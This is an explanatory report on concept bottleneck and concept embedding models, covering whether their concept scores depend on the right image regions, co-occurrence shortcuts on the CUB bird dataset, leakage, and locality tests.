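# Do concept-based explanations hold up when familiar concepts appear in unfamiliar combinations?

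## What is a concept-based explanation, and what does an unfamiliar combination test?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretable machine learning that explains a classifier's output in terms of attributes people already have words for, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak". Earlier techniques mostly marked the pixels that mattered. In this literature, a concept is a human-understandable attribute of an input that a model has to report. Around 2009, before modern deep learning, researchers built classifiers that recognised animals and faces from lists of attributes, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Interest returned when Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, rebuilt modern image networks around named concepts with little loss of accuracy. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than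 100 papers on such models.

### One photograph, start to finish

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts that run in sequence. Given a photograph of a crow, the concept predictor $g$, usually a deep network, takes the pixel values $x$ and outputs a vector $c$ with one score per concept, such as 0.97 for "black wing", 0.95 for "black beak", 0.90 for "medium size" and 0.02 for "red belly". The label predictor $f$, which is much smaller, then uses $c$ to predict the class $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, here "crow". The model is called a bottleneck because $f$ receives only the concept scores, not the pixels. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, $f$ is a single linear layer, so anyone can read off how much each concept score contributed to "crow".

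Training requires images that carry both a class label and concept labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the class from the *true* concept labels. Only at test time does $f$ receive the imperfect scores that $g$ produces.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ actually puts out.
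- Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$, that is, the error on the class plus $\lambda$ times the errors on the concepts.

With $\lambda$ near zero the joint model becomes an ordinary classifier, and with a very large $\lambda$ it approaches the sequential model. In between, the class error feeds back into $g$, so a concept score can move away from its label where that improves class prediction. This improved accuracy somewhat on birds, where the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training, and 17.5% for a standard network without concept training. Average concept error was between 3.1% and 3.4% in all three concept models.

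The word "joint" has since gained another meaning. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) uses "joint CBM" for a model in which one shared network computes every concept score from the whole image. Its version even replaces the trained label predictor with a fixed table. From here on, this report uses "joint CBM" in this wider sense, except when discussing the training mode, because the relevant feature for unfamiliar combinations is the shared network.

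A CBM loses accuracy when its concept list leaves out something the class depends on. To avoid this, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept a vector instead of a single score. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors per concept, $c^+$ for "present" and $c^-$ for "absent", uses them to estimate the probability $p$ that the concept is present, and passes the mixture $p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$ to the label predictor. On a set of celebrity faces with only six labelled concepts, the CEM beat a network without concepts by about 5%. The drawback is that the label predictor receives a whole vector, which can carry much more information than the $p$ shown to the person reading the explanation.

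Both designs allow intervention, in which a person overwrites a wrong concept score and $f$ recomputes the class without retraining. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a black bird with a black beak. If its size is changed from "medium" to "large" and everything else stays constant, the model's prediction may change from "crow" to "raven". In a CEM, the person sets $p$ to 1 or 0, which swaps in the matching vector. Random swaps during training make the label predictor more responsive to such corrections.

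Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on a model that graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. Correcting two of ten clinical concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For bird images, they overwrote related concepts together, because someone who looks at a wing can judge all the concepts about its colour at once. One control model was trained jointly with too little weight on concept errors. Replacing its concept scores with the true values made its grades slightly worse, because $f$ had learned to use the scores for something other than the concepts they were named after.

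### What the explanation promises

A person is supposed to be able to use the concept scores to see what the model detected in the image and to understand why it chose the class. Knab and colleagues describe the second purpose as showing "not just what the model predicted, but why".

The architecture supports the "why" because the class depends on the image only through $c$, so $y$ can change only if $c$ changes. Leakage weakens this support, since scores can carry information about the class beyond what their names mean. The "what" has no such support. Training compares each score with a label, and, as *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) observes, nothing in the training signal ties a concept to a particular area of the image. "It is a crow because the beak is black" explains little if the model inferred the beak's color from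 the wings, so we need to test whether the "black beak" score comes from the beak before relying on the "why".

Given an ontology, a table stating which concept values each class has, a model could in principle recognise a species from its description alone, without having seen it in training. Ngo and colleagues note that this assumes, as the explanation itself does, that each reported concept reflects what is visible in its own region.

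The discussion so far concerns networks with concepts built in from the start. Researchers can also search the activations of an ordinary trained network for concepts, using linear probes (linear classifiers trained on those activations) or sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite the activations as a few active features). These methods don't change the original network, and finding "black beak" in its activations does not show that the network used "black beak" to reach its decision.

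### The bird photographs

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, usually called CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Online crowdworkers marked the location of 15 body parts and labelled each photograph with 312 binary attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

CBM work usually keeps 112 of the 312 attributes, a selection that comes from Koh and colleagues. They first evened out noisy labels by majority vote within each species. For example, if crowdworkers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wing". They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species.

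After the vote, all photographs of a species share the same 112 labels, so the dataset contains at most 200 distinct combinations of concept values out of $2^{112}$ possible ones. Even a new test photograph of a crow therefore has a combination of labels that already appears in the training data.

### What counts as an unseen combination

Let each concept have a list of possible values. A combination picks one value from each list, and the training data cover some combinations and not others. An unseen combination is a set of concept values that never occurred together in training although each value occurred separately. Here is a small case with beaks and tails:

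| | forked tail | fan tail | pointed tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **hooked beak** | seen | seen | seen |
| **cone beak** | seen | seen | held out |
| **needle beak** | seen | seen | seen |

The training images include many cone beaks and many pointed tails but no cone-beaked bird with a pointed tail, so the test uses a bird with both. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) arranges such combinations in grids, holds some cells out of training, and tests whether the model names both values correctly in those cells. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires that the training and test distributions share no combinations. Its example is a model trained on yellow apples and green bananas and then tested on a green apple.

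A spoon-shaped beak would be a different and harder test, because that beak shape never appears in the training data. Camposampiero and colleagues treat this separately, as extrapolation, and none of the models they trained could do it properly. Koh and colleagues also tested familiar birds against strange backgrounds, which is different again because the bird's own concept values still appear in their usual combinations.

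### Why an ordinary test set cannot tell

Suppose we keep only the diagonal of the grid, so that hooked beaks always come with forked tails, cone beaks with fan tails, and needle beaks with pointed tails. Every value still occurs in training. One concept predictor might predict the tail shape from the tail itself, while another predicts it from the beak alone, using the pairings in the training data. Both give the same answer on every photograph from the diagonal, so a larger test set of the same kind can't distinguish them. For a bird with a cone beak and a pointed tail, the first predicts "pointed" and the second predicts "fan".

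CUB is much closer to the diagonal than to the full grid, and its species-wide labels allow an even simpler shortcut. A network could recognise the species and copy that species' row from the label table. The standard network of Koh and colleagues misclassifies the species of 17.5% of test birds. For the other 82.5%, the copied row would be right on all 112 concepts. Only about one concept label in ten is positive, so the labels of two unrelated species would differ on at most about 18% of concepts, and species that a network confuses usually differ on fewer. The overall concept error would therefore be roughly 0.175 × 0.18, or 3%.

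The actual CBMs have roughly the same concept error. This doesn't show that they were copying rows, but we would expect a 3% error on familiar species whether they were or not. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) argue in *SUB* that because the original evaluation used only species from the training set, nobody can tell from it whether the model had learned to identify concepts or had memorised each species' list. Koh and colleagues had themselves conceded in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can reach high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed.

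Ngo and colleagues give an example using a computer-generated bird whose species was absent from training and differs from a familiar species only in the wing. Their joint concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicted the wing that accompanies the bird's beak in the training data, instead of the wing in the image. The resulting list of parts was wrong but matched the familiar species perfectly.

### Three questions to keep apart

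We can ask three questions about a prediction: is the class right, is the concept score right, and is the score grounded, meaning that it depends on the visible evidence for that concept? As the crow example shows, a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others, though people often assume it does.

Suppose the concept list has no entry for size. The model scores "black wing" and "black beak" correctly, and bases each score on the right part of the bird, but wrongly answers "raven". The fault lies in the concept list, which no longer separates a raven from the bird in the image.

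Suppose instead that sunlight glints off the beak. The model does use the beak region, but it mistakes black for grey. The other concept scores outweigh this and the model still answers "crow", so checking only the class would miss the error.

A model can get much more than one beak wrong and still predict the right class. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes bottlenecks made of frozen random projections, which represent no concepts. As the number of projections grew, class accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, approached that of a network with no bottleneck. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, find that models can still combine accurate classes with poor concepts even when the rule that leads from concepts to classes is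 fixed in advance. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the example of a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistook every pedestrian for a red light, and every red light for a pedestrian, would still stop the car whenever it should.

The remaining case is the hardest to notice. The model correctly reports "black beak" and the class is "crow", but the beak score came from the wings. If someone painted the beak yellow, the score would not change. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, describe the same failure with a concept "Red Fruit" that a model predicts from the presence of a fruit bowl. They argue that such a score explains nothing, however accurate it is. They call the missing property locality, which means that a concept's score depends only on the image region that shows the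 concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also treats as well established that high concept accuracy does not make concepts interpretable.

An unseen combination can reveal that a model's concept score isn't based on the part it describes. If black beaks always appear with black wings, a model can infer wing colour from the beak and still be right. When a black beak appears with wings of another colour, that inference produces an error that anyone with labelled images can count. Success on these combinations is easier to interpret than failure. A model that keeps naming the wing colour correctly in held-out combinations is probably not inferring it from the beak. A model that fails may be guessing from the beak, but it may also be using the wing region and misreading wings that look unusual next to an unfamiliar body. Checking whether the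 wrong answer is the colour that usually accompanies the beak more often than chance would predict helps distinguish these explanations.

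## Why can a model report a concept correctly without looking at it?

A model can report a concept correctly without looking at it because the loss that trains the concept predictor doesn't depend on where in the picture a score came from. Suppose a model gives "long tail" a score of $p$ on one photograph. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$ if the label is "long" and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is "short", and training lowers the average over all the photographs. Two predictors with the same scores on the training images therefore have the same loss, even if one responds to tails and the other to beaks.

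### A toy case

A tail predictor trained on three kinds of bird could respond only to the beak, answering "long" for a red beak and "short" for a blue one.

| Bird | Share of training set | Answer from the beak alone |
|---|---|---|
| red beak, long tail | 45% | long |
| blue beak, short tail | 45% | short |
| red beak, short tail | 10% | long (wrong) |
| blue beak, long tail | none | short (wrong) |

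This predictor errs on 10% of the training birds. Of every 55 red-beaked birds in training, 45 have long tails, so the best score it can give "long tail" is 0.82 for a red beak and 0 for a blue one. Its average loss is then 0.26, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that ignores the picture and always answers 0.45, and 0 for one that reads the tail perfectly. Using the beak alone therefore achieves more than half of the possible reduction in loss. The remaining loss exists only because some red-beaked birds have short tails. Without those birds, using the tail would not reduce the training loss any further.

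The predictor is wrong every time on the unseen kind, which has a blue beak and a long tail. It is also fully confident, because no blue-beaked bird in training had a long tail. If the model identifies the beak correctly, it reports "blue beak, short tail", which matches a familiar class exactly, so checking the report against the table of classes doesn't reveal the error. Ngo and colleagues call this cross-concept shortcutting. The term used here, co-occurrence shortcut, also covers cues that aren't concepts. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background, where a detector trained on correct wing labels may still respond to the background.

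Without the third kind of bird, the beak-only predictor and the tail reader both have zero loss, and so does any blend of the two. Training then no longer penalises the shortcut, even with a million more photographs of the same two kinds. Raman and colleagues describe the same situation with fruit. If cherries are the only fruit in a dataset, "Red Fruit" and "Circular Fruit" coincide on every image. Only new combinations, such as strawberries, can separate them.

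Sometimes the loss favours the shortcut. Ngo and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds in which 41% of the training images lack at least one part. Standard training still uses the class's value as the target for every part, including the missing ones. When the tail is missing, a model can lower its loss on "long tail" only by inferring the answer from the rest of the picture.

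### How accurate can a shortcut be?

Raman and colleagues offer a bound. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another one, concept $j$, from those alone. Their Theorem 6.1 works with triplets $(q, i, r)$, which we can call cues: if known concept $i$ has value $r$, guess that concept $j$ has value $q$. The theorem assumes $s$ different cues that each meet two conditions:

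- $P(c_j = q \mid c_i = r) \geq 1 - \alpha$, so when the cue applies, it misleads at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time.
- $P(c_i = r) \geq \beta$, so the cue applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of images.

Then some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error rate $\epsilon$ on concept $j$ of at most

$$\epsilon \leq \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The proof constructs a predictor that goes through the cues in order, follows the first one that applies, and answers 0 if none does. The term $\alpha$ covers the images where a cue applies but misleads, and $(1-\beta)^s$ covers the images where no cue applies. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $s = 10$, the error bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.078$. Ten fairly reliable cues would let a model get the concept right on 92% of images without using the concept's own evidence.

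However, the proof relies on two assumptions that the theorem doesn't state. It multiplies the probabilities that the individual cues fail to apply, which is valid only if the cues are mutually independent. It also assumes that a cue remains just as reliable when the earlier cues don't apply. The bound fails for ten copies of one cue. If that cue applies to 30% of images and the concept is equally likely to be present or absent in the other 70%, no predictor based on those ten concepts can have an error below about 36%.

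Independence also makes the numerical example less impressive. If two independent cues pointed to opposite values, both would apply to at least 9% of images, and one would be wrong each time, which is far more error than $\alpha = 0.05$ allows. All ten cues must therefore point to the same value. At least one cue applies to 97% of images, and the cue followed is right at least 95% of the time, so concept $j$ has that value on at least 92% of images. A predictor that always gave that value, without using any cues, would also meet the bound.

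The relevant shortcuts come from cues that depend on each other. In the toy case, every bird has either a red or a blue beak, so one cue always applies, and errors come only from the 10% of birds on which it misleads. The theorem's general point holds even without independence. The error is at most the chance that the chosen cue misleads plus the chance that no cue applies.

Either way, this is only a statement about which predictors exist. Whether training finds the shortcut or a predictor that uses the tail depends on the network and on which cue is easier to learn, so it takes experiments to settle.

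### One label for the whole species

In CUB, the usual labels make a bird's species a nearly perfect cue for every concept. These class-level labels come from a majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, without exception ($\alpha = 0$). A network that recognises the species can therefore lower its loss by naming the tail's colour even when a branch hides the tail.

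*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the class-level labels with the original per-image ones. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Among the pairs that crowdworkers marked as certain, about 55% of the total, agreement rises only to about 84%.

Some of the disagreement comes from parts that a photograph doesn't show. The majority vote also erases differences within a species, such as those between male and female plumage, and a single crowdworker labelled each photograph, so some labels are simply mistakes. In 64–65% of the disagreements, the crowdworker reported a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. These cases make up roughly 12% of all pairs, against 6% where the class-level label marks a concept as present but the crowdworker did not report it. In both cases, a model lowers its loss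 by predicting the concept from the species instead of from what the photograph shows.

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can reach a concept accuracy well above 82% only by using cues to the species. This goes slightly too far, since a good detector would not repeat the crowdworkers' mistakes. But their own CBM agreed with the class-level labels on 95% of pairs. A model could do that without species cues only if nearly three quarters of the disagreements between the crowdworkers and the class-level labels were the crowdworkers' mistakes.

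They also found that CBMs trained on per-image labels matched the class-level labels on 84% of pairs but the per-image labels on only 80%. The models may have averaged out the crowdworkers' errors, or they may have learned to recognize the species anyway.

### Where the accuracy comes from

The rest of the audit examines how much of a model's accuracy its concepts can explain. Saralajew and colleagues first trained classifiers that received the true per-image labels for the 112 concepts instead of the image. The best of them identified the right species for 37.5% of test birds. With class-level training, their joint CBM reached 72.6% and their CEM reached 76.9%. The 37.5% is a reference point rather than an upper limit, because the labels are noisy and yes-or-no labels omit gradations visible in a photograph. Still, the gap is large enough that the extra accuracy needs an explanation.

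The CEM can report a concept correctly without looking at it partly because its class predictions don't depend on the displayed scores alone. A linear probe given only those scores identified the species of 69.7% of birds, while a probe given the concept vectors identified 75.0%, close to the model's own accuracy. With per-image labels, the gap was much wider, at 52.2% and 68.6%. For the CBM, a probe given only the scores reached 69.0%, compared with the model's own 72.6%. This small gap may only reflect that the CBM's label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was fitted afterwards.

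So the concept scores contain a lot of information about the species. To find out how it gets there, Saralajew and colleagues varied the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one feature. They compared ResNet50, a standard network whose features can draw on most or all of the image, with BagNets, whose features each depend on one small square patch. They trained each model only on concept labels, then trained a linear probe to predict the species from the model's concept scores.

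| Network | Patch, in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species recovered from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

The drop from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information came from outside the patch that shows the concept. Some of that information was probably legitimate, since a wing pattern may not fit into 33 pixels. The researchers also point out that swapping the network changes more than its receptive field.

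Three other design choices mattered. Training BagNet-33 on species labels along with concept labels raised recovered species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, because the class error pulled the scores away from the concepts. Computing all concepts from one shared set of features, instead of separate features for each, lowered both accuracies in this setup. Finally, most scores in a standard CBM depend on the size of the feature vector as well as its direction, so one large vector can switch on many concepts. In a separate test on a standard CBM, removing the dependence on size cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

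### What the scores respond to

BagNet-33 also lets researchers trace each concept score to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in images 224 pixels wide. They counted only cases where the part was visible and the model had correctly reported the concept.

With class-level labels, 80% of the patches for head and bill concepts were in the right place, compared with only 21% for wings, 18% for the body and 1% for tails. The model usually took its evidence for wing, body and tail concepts from the head, which best identifies the species. It reported the tail correctly from the bird's head even though the tail was visible. The small patches did not prevent this, because they limit how much of the image can affect a score but not which part.

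Training on per-image labels spread the evidence more evenly across body parts. Correct placement fell to 59% for the head and rose to 46% for the body and 39% for wings. This supports the view that copied labels cause much of the problem, although tails only reached 8%. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white wing and a white belly, and checked whether the patch was nearer the right part. The model scored 52% with class-level labels and 57% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%.

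They also blurred the part that a concept names and measured how far the concept's score fell. BagNet-33's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than when they blurred a random place. But this average hides the same reliance on the head. Blurring the head lowered head-concept scores by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered that part's concept scores by only 0.135.

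The CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034, barely more than under a random blur. But the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of these cases. Someone reading the scores would see almost no change in them, so they couldn't tell why the prediction was different.

The audit covers one dataset and only familiar species. It suggests that if one species' tail were put on another's body, a tail score that comes from the head would indicate the tail that usually goes with that head, but the audit did not test this.

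### Leakage is a different problem

A concept score leaks if it reveals more about the class, or about another concept, than the true concept label does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage this way using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often call any untrustworthy concept score leaky.

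In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so the correct labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network predicted odd or even from the first network's two scores with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The first network had never trained on the odd-or-even task, but its scores were probabilities, and small differences between them reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5.

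A concept score can leak information about the class even without a co-occurrence shortcut. Suppose a model scores "black beak" from the beak alone but gives crows 0.97 and ravens 0.93. The score is grounded in the beak, but the difference still reveals the species.

The toy birds show that the reverse is also possible. In the two-kind version, beak and tail always go together, so the true tail label already reveals the beak completely (1 bit). A tail score copied from the beak also reveals 1 bit, so by the definition above, nothing has leaked. The measure therefore misses the shortcut in the case where the training data do least to discourage it. With the third kind of bird included, the true tail label reveals only 0.62 bits about the beak, while the copied score reveals 0.99, so a leakage measure would detect the shortcut.

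A test by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez has a similar limitation. They trained several CBMs separately and then swapped their label predictors. If a concept predictor and its label predictor had developed a private code, the swap should sharply reduce accuracy. On simple coloured shapes, models trained with little weight on the concept labels went from nearly perfect accuracy before the swap to chance after it. On CUB, the swap lowered an ordinary joint CBM's accuracy by only half a percentage point. That is good evidence against a private code, but it doesn't show that the concepts are grounded. Models that had all learned to output each species' list would also pass, since their lists would be the same.

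Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, also warns against treating leakage and shortcut learning as one problem. He argues that some leakage is useful when the concept list is incomplete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, and extra information in the scores can make up for the missing concept. This defence doesn't extend to a tail score that comes from the beak, because that score is wrong when the beak and tail don't appear in their usual pairing.

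### Reasoning shortcuts come from missing concept labels

A model takes a reasoning shortcut when it gives a concept the wrong meaning but still satisfies the rule that links concepts to labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. If the sum is 10, the digits could be 1 and 9, 2 and 8, or any of seven other ordered pairs. The model can read every such pair as 8 and 2 and still get the sum right.

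*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains that this problem arises when training does not supervise the concepts directly. Even a few concept labels can therefore help a great deal. Galván-López and colleagues gave their model one labelled image of each digit, and it read 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method without these examples. The toy birds, however, already have correct beak and tail labels on every training image. In the two-kind version, more labels of the same sort can't help, because a model that reads the tail from the beak would still match all of them.

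## Do concept scores depend on the right part of the image in familiar cases?

Judging by tests since 2021, concept scores for familiar birds mostly don't depend on the right part of the image. CBMs trained on more varied data sometimes do much better. None of the tests is conclusive, and they sometimes give conflicting results for the same model.

### Saliency maps

The earliest tests used saliency maps, which show how much each pixel affected a score. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) applied three saliency methods to CBMs trained on CUB. They used training photographs on which the models had named the concept correctly. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and none of the maps for leg colour picked out the leg.

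These were only a few example images, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks. Different saliency methods also give different maps for the same model. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) measured how far each map's strongest pixel was from the annotated bird part. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the photograph, gave a distance about a third larger than two other methods did.

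The other methods did poorly too. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, missed the part by about 100 pixels on average in images 299 pixels wide. The centre of such an image is about 114 pixels from a random point on average, and bird parts tend to be closer to the centre than random points are. The peaks therefore gave very little information about where the part was.

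A map that misses the leg can mean that the model doesn't use the leg or that the map is wrong. To tell which, we need to know whether the maps highlight the right part when a model does use it.

### Concepts that usually appear together

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, relied less on maps and more on comparing accuracy. For each pair of concepts, they split the test images into those that show both concepts or neither, and those that show only one. A model that uses each concept's own evidence to predict it should be about equally accurate on the two groups. On CUB, accuracy on the one-concept images fell as the correlation between the concepts rose, and the accuracy gap between the groups was largest for correlations near 1 and −1.

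The test needs images that break the usual pairing, and real datasets have few of them. In a set of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough images to compare. One was the digits 1 and 2, which had a correlation of 0.64. The model was less accurate on "2" when only one of the digits was present, which suggests that it had learned "2" badly. But erasing the 1 from a sign hardly changed either digit's score, while erasing the 2 changed both, which suggests that "1" was the badly learned concept. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other correlated features also played a role.

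To control the correlation, they generated scenes containing two to four of six solid shapes, with random sizes, colours and materials. They then varied how often a torus and an icosphere, a ball made of flat triangles, appeared together. If each of these two shapes appears in half of the images and their correlation is $\rho$, then $(1-\rho)/2$ of the images contain only one of them. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 5%.

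On test scenes in which the shapes were uncorrelated, accuracy on the torus stayed high at every training correlation, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once that correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, the drop came at a lower correlation. In networks trained on one concept each, icosphere accuracy was 93.4% at a correlation of 0.88 and 71.9% at 0.94, where the share of images with only one of the shapes is half as large. The drop depends on how many such images the model learns from and which of the two shapes is easier to recognise, so 0.9 is not a general threshold.

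Heidemann and colleagues examined a model trained at a correlation of 0.89 on half of the data. Its icosphere accuracy looked fine on an ordinary test set with the same correlation as the training data. The problem showed up when they split the test images into the two groups, when they removed the icosphere from the scene, and when they checked whether the saliency map peaked on the icosphere.

At a correlation of 1, the training images never show one shape without the other, so the uncorrelated scenes include unseen combinations. In those scenes, the model was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time. If a scene holds two, three or four different shapes with equal probability, the torus and icosphere are both present or both absent in about 44% of scenes. A model that repeated its torus answer for the icosphere would therefore be right about 44%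 of the time.

The researchers repeated this for all 15 pairs of shapes. In some pairs both accuracies fell, as with the cube (66.1%) and the sphere (78.4%). A model that always gives the same answer for both shapes gets exactly one right whenever only one is present, so its two accuracies should add up to about 144%. In every pair, they added up to between 142% and 147%. The models had evidently stopped distinguishing the two concepts, and the pairs differed only in which shape the shared answer followed.

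When the network failed to learn the cube because it always appeared with a cone or a torus, accuracy on the cylinder also fell, to about 80%, even though the cylinder wasn't correlated with anything. Heidemann and colleagues think that the network normally learns features that help it recognize both cubes and cylinders, but that it didn't learn them here.

Playing cards provide the opposite case, in which concepts vary freely. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained CBMs on pictures of three cards, with each of the 52 cards as a concept. When they dealt the cards at random, the saliency maps put 70–80% of the positive relevance for most concepts on the right card. In a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30–40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

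They then used only six fixed hands, containing 11 different cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but for most concepts the relevance no longer fell on the right card. The two and four of hearts, for instance, appeared only together, in the straight flush. The four of clubs appeared in two hands, and its score did depend on its own card. But appearing in more than one hand didn't guarantee this, since the five of diamonds appeared in three and its score still depended on other cards.

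This experiment shows that saliency maps can find the right region when a model uses it, so the poor maps on the CUB bird images are probably not just a fault of the method. Every card label was also correct, so concepts that always appear together can cause the problem even without labelling errors like those in CUB.

Results on chest X-rays were less clear. For every concept, less than 40% of the relevance fell inside the areas radiologists marked. Labels specific to each X-ray did better than shared class-level labels for some concepts, such as consolidation, but worse for others, such as lung opacity.

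### Where a model looks and how accurate it is

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the saliency test into a benchmark. They cropped each CUB photograph to the bird, drew a box of 90 × 90 pixels around the strongest point of a concept's map, and counted how often the box contained the annotated part. For standard CBMs, it did so 19–26% of the time with five convolutional networks and 12–14% with three vision transformers. At the usual image width of 224 pixels, the box covers about a sixth of the picture, so a randomly placed box would not do much worse.

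The transformer with the lowest score, 11.7%, gave the standard CBM its highest species accuracy, 81.5%. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, found an even larger difference between two versions of one model. Attention peaked at the right part in 70.4% of cases in the version trained on part locations, but in only 8.0% in the version without that training. Species accuracy differed much less, at 88.9% with the training and 86.4% without it.

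A model can attend to the right part of an image and still score concepts wrongly. For one Tennessee warbler image in Ramachandram, the model attended to the right regions but gave three wrong concepts scores of at least 0.97.

### Three measures of locality

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the score changes. Huang and colleagues give the example of a bird whose "grey forehead" score was 86.4% with its head and 82.7% after they removed the head. Raman and colleagues turned this idea into three measures of locality:

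- **Locality leakage** keeps the concept's own region fixed and searches for the change to all other pixels that moves the score the most. The result is the average over all concepts. A value of 1 means that outside pixels alone can move scores from one extreme to the other. Despite the name, this is not leakage in the sense used earlier.
- **Locality intervention** compares an image with other real images that have the same value for the concept and takes the largest difference in score. A perfect concept predictor would give all of them the same score.
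- **Locality masking** covers either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept with a constant colour and compares the effects on the score.

For masking, let $M(x,j)$ be the image $x$ with the region of concept $j$ covered, and let $g(x)_j$ be the score for that concept. With $k$ concepts, the effect of covering the relevant region is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|g(M(x,j))_j-g(x)_j\right|.$$

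Let $S(x,j)$ be the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of $j$. The effect of covering an irrelevant region is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S(x,j)|}\sum_{j'\in S(x,j)}\left|g(M(x,j'))_j-g(x)_j\right|.$$

If a model respects locality, the first number should be large and the second close to zero.

Locality intervention is the hardest of the three to interpret. Two photographs of black-winged birds also differ in the wings themselves, so a difference in the "black wing" score may come from the wing. The measure takes the largest difference, so a large error on one photograph can determine the result. Raman and colleagues used it mainly to study the variety of the training data.

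### Adversarial changes outside the region

Raman and colleagues first measured locality leakage on simple pictures with one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. They chose each shape independently, so one shape gave no information about another. All their convolutional models, which had three to seven layers, reached perfect concept accuracy, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every model and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. Leakage still reached 1.0 in seven-layer models when the researchers held the number of parameters or the receptive field constant. In simple fully connected networks, however, more depth did not consistently increase leakage.

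This shows that outside pixels can control a score even when accuracy is perfect. It isn't evidence of a co-occurrence shortcut, though, because these pictures contained no co-occurrence to exploit. The search looks for the worst possible change, which may resemble nothing in the training data. When the researchers penalised large changes, they still found slightly changed images with a locality leakage near 1. Even so, small changes designed to fool a network wouldn't normally occur in a photograph.

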